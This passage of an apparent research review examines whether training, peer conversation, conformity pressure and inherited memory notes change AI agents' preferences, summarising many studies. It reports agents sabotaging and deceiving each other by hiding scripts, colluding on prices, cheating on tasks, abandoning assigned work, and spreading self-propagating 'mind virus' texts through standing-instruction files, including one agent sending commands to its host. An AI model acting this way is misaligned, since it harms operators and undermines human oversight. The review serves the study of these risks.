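One test involved self-driving cars that must sacrifice somebody. Both copies endorsed saving more lives, but the selfish copy was less willing to buy such a car when its family might be at risk. The moral copy's answer didn't depend on who was in the car. The original GPT-4o consistently put others before itself.

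The other test was a market with two sellers. The benchmark was the price at the Nash equilibrium.

| Version of GPT-4o | Instructions that encourage collusion | Instructions that stress competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above equilibrium |
| Trained to be selfish | Moderately above equilibrium | At equilibrium |
| Trained to be moral | Above equilibrium, but the lowest of the three | Well below equilibrium |

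This is fairly good evidence that training can change an effective preference. The differences appeared in situations unlike the training games, and the instructions affected both trained copies' prices less than the original's. So a changed preference can change what a model does in a given setting and also make it less sensitive to that setting.

It is less clear what the moral copy learned. If *homo moralis* considers only the two sellers, it should charge more than the equilibrium price, because both earn more when both charge more. But the moral copy charged less when the instructions stressed competition. It may have learned to act like a generally decent person, who also cares about customers, instead of the formula. That would fit the persona account well, though the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

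Mazeika and colleagues changed preferences more directly. They had a language model simulate six American citizens for each question, using profiles drawn from census data, and trained a small Llama model to match how the simulated citizens voted. On new questions, the model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Its open-ended answers matched its highest-ranked option 30.0 percent of the time, down from 36.6, so the new ranking guided its other answers slightly less well than the old one had.

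### Why a role can matter as much as a preference

Even if the persona account is right, its reassuring conclusion doesn't follow, because a role has the same consequences as a preference if the conditions that prompt it keep returning. Suppose a sales agent exaggerates only when playing a competitor, and nine in ten of its customers mention a rival's offer. Those customers hear exaggerated claims whether the agent prefers to exaggerate or is only playing a role that calls for it. Starting a new conversation restores the agent's honesty only until the next customer mentions a rival.

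Operators have more options if a model has taken on a role than if its preferences have changed. They can change the instructions or keep news of rival offers out of the conversation, without more training. But they have to know which cues trigger the role, and in a real market those cues may be impossible to remove.

Training can also make an occasional role the default. In the earlier example, a conversation raises the chance of a ruthless seller only until it ends, while training changes the 1 percent chance that every conversation starts with. Suppose training raises that chance to 10 percent. In a test without rivals, the model would still act as an honest seller nine times in ten, but a single message from a rival would now make the ruthless seller more likely than not. Before training, it took two. A test in a neutral setting could therefore miss most of the change.

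A system might have a preference that none of its personas hold. Anthropic imagines a model that is trained to keep users engaged and learns a simple mechanism for switching to whichever persona holds a user's attention. None of the personas need care about engagement, but across many conversations, the best way to predict the system's behaviour would be to assume it ranks engagement first. Competition for users could reward this mechanism, and researchers would miss it if they studied one persona at a time. Anthropic thinks its account may become less accurate as developers do more post-training, although it had not noticed this happening in 2025.

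### How to tell a role from a preference

The return of the old behaviour in a fresh conversation is weak evidence for the role account, because a preference acquired during the earlier conversation would disappear too. Researchers therefore have to test the agent before the conversation ends. They could tell it that the contest is over and give it an unrelated task in a different role, while leaving the record of the rivalry in place. If the agent was playing a part, it should go back to its earlier choices. If it still favours its own advantage, for example when dividing credit among colleagues, supporters of the role account would need another explanation. The investment-fund experiments suggested that agents also tend to continue patterns in their own past replies, so researchers should replace those replies with neutral ones in some runs.

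When training has changed the weights, the most informative test would remove the Assistant's role entirely. Anthropic tried something close to this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message written in a user's voice. The message promised one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, either a harmless question about dice or a request to help poison a city's water. The model wrote the coin result that led to the dice question 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it generally favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer. The model Anthropic had trained it from typically stayed near 50 percent.

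So the preferences that training gave the Assistant also affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Anthropic doesn't regard this as decisive, because the Assistant's traits might leak into the model's other characters. But researchers could use the same method to study competition. They could train one copy of a model to sell against rivals and another to do the same job without them, then have each copy write text in which a coin toss decides between an honest sales pitch and an exaggerated one. If only the copy trained against rivals favoured the exaggerated pitch, and did so in the voices of several unrelated characters, its preference would no longer depend on playing a competitor. If it favoured exaggeration only when the text described a contest, the result would support the role account.

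## Evidence from agents that talk to one another

AI agents can change their answers even with nobody to talk to, so closer agreement after a group discussion doesn't prove that they influenced each other. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) ran the same agents with and without a discussion to find out how much of the change the discussion causes.

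### Agents that change their answers alone

Each run had ten agents, all on the same model, and the main topic was government subsidies for electric cars. A one-sentence persona gave each agent a starting position. In each of twenty rounds, every agent wrote a statement after reading what the others had written in the previous round. It then rated six claims about subsidies, three for and three against, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers turned the ratings into a score from −1 (firmly against subsidies) to +1 (firmly in favour). If the six claims count equally, the score is

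x = Σ sₖ(qₖ − 4) / 18

Here qₖ is the rating of claim k, and sₖ is +1 for a claim in favour of subsidies and −1 for a claim against. An agent that rates every claim 6 scores 0, so agreeing with everything doesn't count as support. An agent that rates the claims in favour 6 and the claims against 2 scores 0.67.

In the control, the agents answered the same survey every round and could still see their own recent answers, but neither read nor wrote statements.

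Some runs used five committed supporters and five committed opponents, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity and the head of a taxpayers' union who opposes large public spending on principle. Without discussion, every agent on the five models tested stayed on its own side for all twenty rounds. With discussion, the models differed widely:

| Model | Agents still on their side after discussion | Average change in score without discussion | Average change in score with discussion |
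|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0.26 | 0.51 |

GPT-4.1's agents kept their sides, and those that supported subsidies became more extreme, moving from 0.67 to 0.91 on average. Only 60 percent of Claude Opus 5's agents kept their side. Another 20 percent crossed to the other side, and the remaining 20 percent presumably ended at exactly zero. Claude Opus 5's agents moved about half as far without discussion as with it, so discussion accounts for only about half of the movement, although it accounts for every agent that left its side. These figures come from three runs of ten agents. Agents in the same run influence each other, so the figures are weaker evidence than thirty separate agents would provide.

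Other runs used a mixed panel of less committed personas, spread evenly from opposition to support. In these runs, the researchers measured the spread of opinion by the standard deviation of the ten scores, which started at 0.47.

| Model | Final spread with discussion | Final spread without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 |
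| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Without the control, the final spread after discussion could only be compared with the initial 0.47, and discussion would appear to bring every model's agents closer together. Claude Opus 5's agents did converge a lot, but they converged just as much without discussion. For GPT-4.1, the comparison would show only half the real effect, because its agents drift apart when left alone. For Claude Sonnet 5, it would show an effect in the wrong direction, because its agents converged less when they talked than when they didn't.

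Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that agents in the control not only have no peers but also write no statements. An agent that defends its position in writing every round may hold it more firmly, which might explain the result for Claude Sonnet 5. To separate the two effects, agents would have to write statements that nobody reads.

When agents could choose whom to listen to, GPT-4.1's agents mostly chose those who shared their view, and the spread of opinions stayed higher, at 0.44. Claude Opus 5's agents chose without regard to opinion and converged as before. In runs where all the agents started neutral, no model's agents split into camps.

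These results cover only stated values, because the agents answered a survey and never had to spend a budget or cast a vote that counted. The researchers also assigned the agents their opinions, so an agent whose opinion changes may be dropping a role rather than giving up a preference.

Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, tracked opinions without repeated surveys. Each round, agents read the opinions of agents they followed and rewrote their own short opinion, and a separate model scored the texts afterwards. Two campaigners sent messages for and against a claim. Opinions also moved in matched runs without campaigners, and on some of the eight claims this movement accounted for a sizeable part of the campaigns' apparent effect. The agents in these runs still read each other's opinions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the campaigns, not of conversation.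 The remaining effect depended more on how well the evidence supported a claim than on which side was campaigning. Some campaigners didn't argue for their assigned side when it conflicted with the evidence.

In a pilot, Nasim and Fay let the agents choose their own opening opinions. Every agent hedged, and every opinion scored exactly zero. The researchers had to assign disagreements before they could test whether the agents influenced one another's opinions.

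### Assigned values and expressed values

An agent may also fail from the start to express its assigned values. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave about 1,200 agents the backgrounds and values of real people who had answered the World Values Survey. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and another from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The agents met in pairs to discuss topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. Each agent had about six conversations and had access to summaries of its earlier ones. Another model judged from the dialogue which values each agent expressed.

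| Model | Expressed assigned values in first two conversations | Drifted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

The population nevertheless ended up looking very different from the one the researchers had specified. They had assigned traditional and survival values to 10 percent of the agents, but by the end the judge found this combination in 18 percent of GPT-4o's agents, 37 percent of Gemini's and 39 percent of Gemma's. Agents with moderate values on both scales fell from 20 percent to between 7 and 13 percent. Most of this distortion must have been present early on, so comparing only the assigned values with the final ones would overstate how much conversation changed the agents.

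The low drift figures probably understate the effect of conversation, because Atif and colleagues compared an agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. A partner could also have influenced the agent during those first conversations. Still, some of the early failure came from the personas. When the researchers removed details such as age, country and occupation for a sample of 82 agents, GPT-4o's success rate rose to 71 percent. Instructions to be persuasive made failure more likely on all three models. The judge again scored what agents said, and no agent acted on its values.

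Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured peer influence more directly by varying what the peers said while keeping everything else the same. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each of 56 values, such as friendship and national security. Before answering, an agent saw five other agents' answers, some of them from agents with instructions to endorse or reject the value as strongly as possible. A judging model scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers fitted a straight line:

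agent's score = slope × peers' average score + constant

The average slope was 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. So if the peers' average rises by two points, GPT-4o's score rises by about 0.8. The slope also depended on the value being scored. With the small model Qwen3-8B, agents' scores barely changed for true friendship or self-discipline but closely followed their peers' scores for preserving their public image.

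These differences matter when answers pass through several layers of agents. Liu and colleagues put pressure on only the first layer and compared values with slopes of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. If each later layer passes on only the fraction of the shift given by the slope, four more layers would leave 92 percent, 12 percent and less than 1 percent of the original shift, respectively. The measured shifts likewise persisted where the slope was high and faded quickly where it was low.

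The researchers also tried a more realistic writing task with a planner, a drafter and a reviser. When only the planner was told to promote a particular value, that value reached the final text almost intact. A drafter that follows the plan is doing its job and might write something else if the plan were its own, so this result is less worrying than it sounds. Liu and colleagues say they measure expressed values, and they leave open how these relate to anything inside the model.

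### Following the majority

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people answered an easy visual question after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group on about 32 percent of the critical trials, but on only about 5.5 percent when one ally gave the right answer, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested also conforms. The models readily adopted a group's answer if it was close to their own but hardly ever if it was far away, and ten peers often had no more effect than five. A few agents that suggest a series of small, plausible steps might therefore move a model further than a crowd that demands one big change.

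Models also follow majorities when there is no right answer. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless options at random. They then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it the others' current choices and asked it to choose again, without telling it to agree with anyone. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. *Science Advances* later published a version of the study, which Dolan (2026) described in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*.

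Let m be the share of agents that support option A minus the share that support B. For almost every model, the probability that an agent chose A was close to

P(A) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the strength of the pull towards the majority. Suppose 60 percent of the group supports A, so that m is 0.2. If β is 0, the agent tosses a coin. If β is 1, it chooses A about 60 percent of the time, which simply reproduces the existing split. If β is 3, it chooses A about 77 percent of the time, so the majority grows. Agreement can emerge only when β is above 1.

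The pull toward the majority usually weakened in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, and compared this with the limited size of informal human groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) suggests a simpler explanation, that models have trouble spotting a slim majority in a long list. When the majority was clear, agents followed it whatever the size of the group. The explanation remains disputed because De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference on simple counting tasks as lists grew longer.

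These agents did make choices, but the options meant nothing, so there was no earlier preference for the group to overturn. For that, the agents need to favour one side. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from cats or dogs to gun rights or gun control. They added a bias h, which acts like extra support for the side that the model favours:

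P(A) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

When β = 2 and the bias towards A is h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A about 69 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the others support B, it chooses A only about 8 percent of the time. A group that starts with 90 percent supporting B settles at about 94 percent, even though each member leans towards A. With β still at 2, the same group would return to favouring A if the bias were above about 0.27, for example at 0.3.

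According to the fitted curves, groups could get stuck on the side they don't favour for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 percent with GPT-5 mini. The researchers call any group misaligned if it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split, even though a few of the pairs were harmless choices such as pizza or pasta.

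The researchers also tried to reverse groups' preferences by adding stubborn agents, which never changed their position. When 35 stubborn agents that supported biological sex classification joined 50 Gemma agents that favoured gender self-identification, the Gemma group switched to classification and still favoured it after the stubborn agents had left. In the same test with renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

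The individual Gemma agents did not change their preferences. They seem to pass one test for such a change, since their answers stayed changed after the original cause was gone, but they were still under pressure. Each agent continued to see a list of 49 others, nearly all of whom supported classification. The agents had no memory and couldn't see even their own previous answer, and De Marzo and colleagues note that an agent questioned alone still gives its original view. The agents used the same rule throughout to turn a list of opinions into an answer, and only the list changed. The group's effective preference did change, if we treat the whole group as one agent.

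Following others can also be a sensible way to learn. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages. On mathematics questions, discussion made the groups more accurate, and agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. On political statements, group opinion often moved to the political right. An agent that corrects its arithmetic has changed a belief rather than a preference, and some of the political movement may also be a change in belief. The results for Claude Opus 5 raise the question of how far such agents would have moved alone.

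Groups of agents don't always make good use of what their members know. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the better one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85 percent of the time, but groups on the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. The agents that voted wrongly therefore lacked information or gave too little weight to what other agents told them, rather than preferring worse candidates.

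### Conversations designed to make beliefs more extreme

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) had one agent, the influencer, try to radicalise another, the target. The targets ran on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 3,309 personas based on respondents to an American social survey. The influencer first found a belief that was important to the target, and the target picked an unimportant one from a list (for example, that mountains are more inspiring than beaches). The influencer then promoted each belief in a separate 30-turn conversation, and discussed the same belief neutrally in a matched control.

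Every five turns, the targets rated how important the belief was and how warmly they felt towards its supporters and opponents. They also reported how much money and time they would give to it, and whether they would support violent protest or go to war for it. The researchers left these questions and answers out of the conversation so that they couldn't influence later turns.

All the measures rose relative to the controls, even for unimportant beliefs, though in that case the effect on support for violent protest was small and took about ten turns to appear. The effects were larger for important beliefs. To compare the two, Seckin and colleagues subtracted each control first:

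Δ = (important − its control) − (unimportant − its control)

This difference was positive from the start of the conversation and grew as it went on. Seckin and colleagues attribute the early gap to targets already caring more about the important belief. That explanation is doubtful because the control targets discussed the same belief, so subtracting their answers should have removed that effect.

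They also checked whether the change spread to other beliefs. Answers about a related belief rose along with answers about the important one, while answers about the unimportant belief stayed fairly stable. This makes it less likely that the targets were just giving higher numbers to everything. But some of the related beliefs were very close to the originals, so the change could still be quite narrow. For example, one target believed that time outdoors improves well-being, and its related belief was that fresh air and hard work promote clarity.

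The questions about money and time were hypothetical, so these are stated values as well. A model that says it would go to war over a mild opinion may be playing an extremist rather than saying what it would do, and wording the war question differently changed the results. The influencer's arguments were also still in the conversation when the targets answered. The study provides good evidence that one agent can push another's answers to extremes, and replications on two other models gave similar results, but it provides much less evidence that the targets' choices would change.

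### What peers do

An agent may respond differently to what its peers do than to what they say. In tests with scripted teammates by the security company Check Point, arguments for breaking a rule lowered violations, but seeing teammates change their minds raised them. This is possibly because an open argument for misconduct draws attention to the rule, while a teammate's change of mind makes breaking it seem normal. Agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also cited their peers' conduct.

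However, agents can also behave alike without influencing one another. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. An observer who arrived later might easily mistake the matching names for conformity. Anthropic points out that copies of a model tend to do similar things in similar situations, so if one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too.

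Anthropic also placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game and instructed each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The agents chose to coordinate, but this doesn't point to a new preference for cooperation, because keeping prices high served the profit goal they had been given.

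The clearest conflict came when Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model incompatible instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. All the models tested soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 planned to give its script an innocuous name so that the others wouldn't find it.

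Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, though the agents had sometimes locked each other out first. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents apologised in notes to each other, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

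Changed beliefs, more than new goodwill, explain most of the shift from sabotage to truces. The agents sabotaged one another because they assumed the others were enemies, and made truces when they realised that the others merely had different orders. The same ranking of preferences could explain both behaviours: finish the job, stop anyone who attacks it, and settle with colleagues who have a legitimate job of their own. The older models may have had much the same ranking but been worse at working out what the others were trying to do.

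Several episodes with Mythos 5 are harder to explain in this way. The agents agreed to a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers then gave up the task their users had assigned them. But they may have preferred a fair settlement to an endless fight all along, in which case the contest gave them a chance to act on that preference. The agent working in Rust had less to give up. It pursued its original goal by negotiation instead of sabotage, looking for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust.

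## Evidence on whether changes last and spread through memory

Many of the agents that made truces in Anthropic's experiment also left notes for one another. Notes, shared team files, and posts on a network that other agents read can all preserve information after a conversation ends.

The influence of an agent's saved notes depends partly on where the software puts them. OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents, loads one file into the system prompt at the start of every session and lets the agent edit it. The agent then reads its own old notes as standing instructions. Other files have no effect until an agent opens them.

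### Overwork and inherited notes

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and his co-authors Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen tested whether working conditions change the political attitudes that agents express. They published the results in February 2026 as Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Free Systems is Hall's research lab). They told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four, and had it summarise a technical document according to strict rules. Across 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, they varied four things:

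| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with specific feedback, or five to six rounds of revision with no explanation of what was wrong |
| Pay | Equal, unequal according to performance, unequal by coin toss, or higher for a system with a human operator |
| Manager | Respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

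The researchers tested all 32 combinations. Afterwards, each agent rated its agreement with political statements from 1 to 7. The statements covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI.

With all three models, agents whose work was repeatedly sent back expressed less faith in the system. The largest effect was on agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more favourable to redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality, and more likely to say that AI companies should treat their models fairly. The other two models showed no such differences. Pay and the manager's tone had little effect on any of the models.

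The average shift was 2 to 5 percent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. For Sonnet, the shift was about 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium to large effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen overworked Sonnet agent would express less faith in the system than a randomly chosen lightly worked one about 66 percent of the time. But these labels come from research on people, who differ much more than repeated sessions of one model do. If Sonnet's shift was 0.3 points, its standard deviation was only about half a point, so a small change in its answers counts as a medium to large effect.

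It is also unclear which part of the grinding work mattered, because those agents had longer conversations, more criticism and less explanation than the others. Separating the effect of repetition from that of rejection would require a group that did just as many rounds but had its work accepted each time. An agent that sees good work rejected for no stated reason has grounds to doubt its manager's fairness, so part of the shift could be a change in belief. That explanation fits less well with the new enthusiasm for restructuring society, since one bad manager is little evidence about society.

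In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers asked agents to write a two- or three-paragraph note for a future copy of themselves that would work in a different setting. They then gave these notes to new agents and assigned those agents the light work. On average, new agents that received notes from overworked agents still expressed the more sceptical attitudes, even though their own work had gone well.

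The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro told its successor to "guard your internal state against the frustration of being unheard" and simply do the task. So a note can apparently affect an agent's political answers even when it recommends obedience. The successor may be responding to the description of a bad workplace as it would to a newspaper story. Researchers could test this by giving some agents the same description but attributing it to a stranger. If their answers moved just as far, the effect would not depend on the note coming from an earlier version of the agent.

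The follow-up was also too small to measure how much of the shift survived. Even if all 320 sessions had gone into one comparison, with 160 on each side, the margin of error would be about 0.2 standard deviations either way, over a third of Sonnet's original effect. Yet the surviving share decides whether inherited attitudes fade or accumulate. Suppose each session of grinding work adds g points to an agent's scepticism and its notes preserve a fraction r of whatever was there before. Then

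next shift = r × previous shift + g

and the shift settles at g/(1 − r) if the agent keeps doing such work. With g at 0.3 and r at one half, it never exceeds 0.6 points, and three sessions of light work remove seven eighths of it. If r is 0.9, the shift climbs towards 3 points, half the width of the scale, and three light sessions remove only about a quarter. Free Systems tested one handover, and a study of this question would need a chain of ten or so.

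### Role-play, suspicion and missing behaviour

Hall and his co-authors accept that "roleplaying" is, in a sense, an accurate description of what their agents did. Imas, in his own posting of *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, puts "preferences" in quotation marks when he asks whether they drift. In an interview in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), Hall says that models were trained on a lot of online complaints about capitalism, and that thankless tasks lead them to write like the people who complain. A reader of Imas's version similarly argued that the models recognised the pattern of a frustrated worker under bad management and completed it. The reader thought the notes passed to later agents were the important result, because text that no human reviews can affect those agents whether or not the attitudes in it are real.

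The second caveat is that some of the agents' writing showed they knew they were in a study. Agents in every condition answered the same survey, so this awareness alone would not explain the results. But a manager who rejects adequate work five times with the same sentence looks more like part of an experiment than one who accepts it, so the grinding work may have made agents more suspicious. They might then have written what they thought the researchers wanted. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* describes a design that could help test this: one group of models gets no information about observation, another works under normal research conditions, and a third learns that people will log, publish and review its reasoning. If overwork had the same effect in all three groups, suspicion would be a less likely explanation.

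Hall, Imas and Nguyen published on Substack, without peer review. Imas defended this by saying that the models would be out of date by the time a journal published the results, according to Infobae's *La sociedad necesita una reestructuración radical* (2026). But the study didn't measure any choices, and publishing quickly doesn't make up for that. Hall told Gilson in June that the team still wanted to connect the attitudes to behaviour, for example by checking whether an overworked agent summarises the news differently. Until someone does this, the study is evidence that stated values can pass from one session to the next through notes, but it leaves open whether effective preferences do too.

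### Ideas that get agents to pass them on

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded what agents went on to do. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads agents that adopt it to pass it on to others. To produce mind viruses, they had a language model rewrite candidate texts over many rounds and kept those that spread best.

In one setting, six agents shared a programming project. Five had ordinary instructions to write code, while the sixth was told to spread an idea and could only send messages. The ideas tested were concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. Near the end, the researchers warned the agents that their contexts were about to disappear and gave them a last chance to write in their memory files. A judging model counted an agent as converted only if its file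 clearly advocated the idea.

The two benign ideas spread widely, though DeepSeek V3.2 failed to write the idea about AI welfare into its memory. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Spread was much weaker when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convert the rest.

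Some agents changed what they worked on as well as what they wrote in their notes. In one run, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 began writing software to interpret whale calls. In another, agents running Gemini 3 Flash dropped their tasks and created files to preserve the new goal. Seriously harmful actions were rare. Agents sent commands to the cloud service that hosted them in only one of 20 trials involving AI supremacy, though with so few trials the true rate could be as high as about 25 percent.

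This is better evidence of a changed effective preference than a survey answer, since the agents gave up assigned work for something else, but it is not conclusive. The first agent also handed out tasks, so a colleague that took up the whale project may have thought its assignment had changed. Most of this also happened while the messages were still in the conversation, and erasing the conversation is a better test of whether a change lasts.

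In a second setting, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs and lose their conversation after each meeting. An idea could survive only if the agent that heard it wrote it to a file, noticed it when it next started up, and raised it with the next agent. If each meeting passes on an idea with probability p, the idea spreads in a large population when the agents that hold it meet more than 1/p others on average.

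For ideas that asked agents to carry out a particular action, that probability depended heavily on where an agent had stored the text:

| Where the agent stored the idea | Share of carriers | Success in passing it on | Meetings needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file loaded as standing instructions | 88% | 55% | About 2 |
| Some other file | 12% | 17% | About 6 |

Carriers in the second group usually failed because they never brought the idea up. The carrier was at fault in 68 percent of their attempts, and the other agent refused or otherwise failed to take up the idea in only 14 percent. An agent can therefore keep a text in its files without the text much affecting what it does.

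### Which agents resisted

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the tests with actions. Even when the researchers wrote the idea into the first agent's standing instructions, the agent refused to follow them, deleted the text and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less so when its standing instructions gave it no identity. More capable models were not always more resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

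Whether an ideology spread also depended on its content. The researchers never saw a harmful ideology spread between agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, although benign ones did. Similarly, in the experiments on coding agents, the agents abandoned instructions more easily when doing so fitted values they had probably acquired in training. The effect of inherited text seems to depend partly on whether it conflicts with those values. But Haiku did pass on some harmful actions when the text presented them as useful housekeeping, so its resistance depended on recognising the harm.

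The most effective defense the researchers tried was adding a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions that warned about patterns of thought that promote their own spread. Almost no agent with this warning adopted an idea, and the protection held even when the researchers tried to develop new ideas to overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded its partner to remove the idea from the partner's instructions.

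Adopting an idea seems to have changed mostly what the agents believed about the text, rather than what they wanted. The carriers seem to have followed the text partly because they took it for a sensible routine left by an earlier session. When a warned agent explained what it was, they readily rejected it in favour of values they still had, which would be surprising if what they wanted had changed. However, some carriers gave their own reasons for continuing. One said that the idea of building a tradition across erased sessions appealed to it.

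Agents with coding tasks were also less likely to spread an idea, mostly because they got distracted and forgot. Telling agents they were on a social network made them more suspicious of messages. The experiments probably overstate the danger to a busy agent in these respects, because most of the agents started with no work and somebody to talk to. But the researchers developed their ideas mainly against Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so rates on other models may be low partly because the researchers didn't try as hard to influence them.

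### How ideas change as agents pass them on

An idea could keep spreading while losing its original subject. In one chain of up to ten meetings, a text about the rights of AI systems became an invitation to treat the next mind as real. Another chain began with American dominance and ended by observing that agents depend on the hardware and operating system they run on. The share of agents passing something on did not fall as the original ideology faded.

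Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute these changes to retelling and to the way each new idea blended with the helpful character described in the agents' default instructions. Agents tended to restate a message in a form they found more acceptable. The texts that lasted generally included a request to copy them word for word.

Selection here favors the texts that the most agents copy, whether or not those texts help the agents or their operators. A text that distracts agents from profitable work can spread within a team while the company loses money, at least until somebody notices and deletes the files. In the competition between AI systems that Hendrycks describes, by contrast, customers and developers do the copying.

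Cultural evolution can also favour useful strategies. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents played a game in which one gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents could see how others had recently behaved. After each generation, the agents with the most resources survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative and finished with the highest scores, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs of the same model, so a group's early strategies could affect its outcome.

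Those models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The finding more likely to hold for newer models is that the same model can behave quite differently, without any training, depending on which strategies it inherits. Even selfish agents may give when others will see their record, so this does not show that cooperative preferences evolved. If agents from the last generation still gave more than those from the first in a single anonymous round, the inherited strategies would have changed something besides how agents respond to reputation.

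### Precedents in shared work

Agents that work in the same files can also affect each other without trying to persuade each other. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents tried to solve mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and cheating suddenly spread through the group. Other agents tried to stop it but lacked the tools. The agents who took up cheating may have been imitating others, or they may have changed tactics after seeing that cheating worked, while still wanting the same thing.

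A small test by a software developer suggests that seeing a bad example is not enough to make an agent copy it. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted a shortcut for passing tests in a code repository, marked it as approved, and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on the repository 200 times. The agent never removed the shortcut, but it never copied it either, which suggests a true copying rate below about 1.5 percent in that setup.

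Mawer contrasts this with a Harvard preprint, which reported that 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. He concludes that cheating spreads more through the rules for accepting work than through the code itself. His test involved only one product and one kind of shortcut, but his explanation is plausible. An agent that sees a teammate's cheat accepted learns that cheating works and that nobody will object, which it can't easily learn from an old shortcut in a file. It might then cheat even if its preferences haven't changed.

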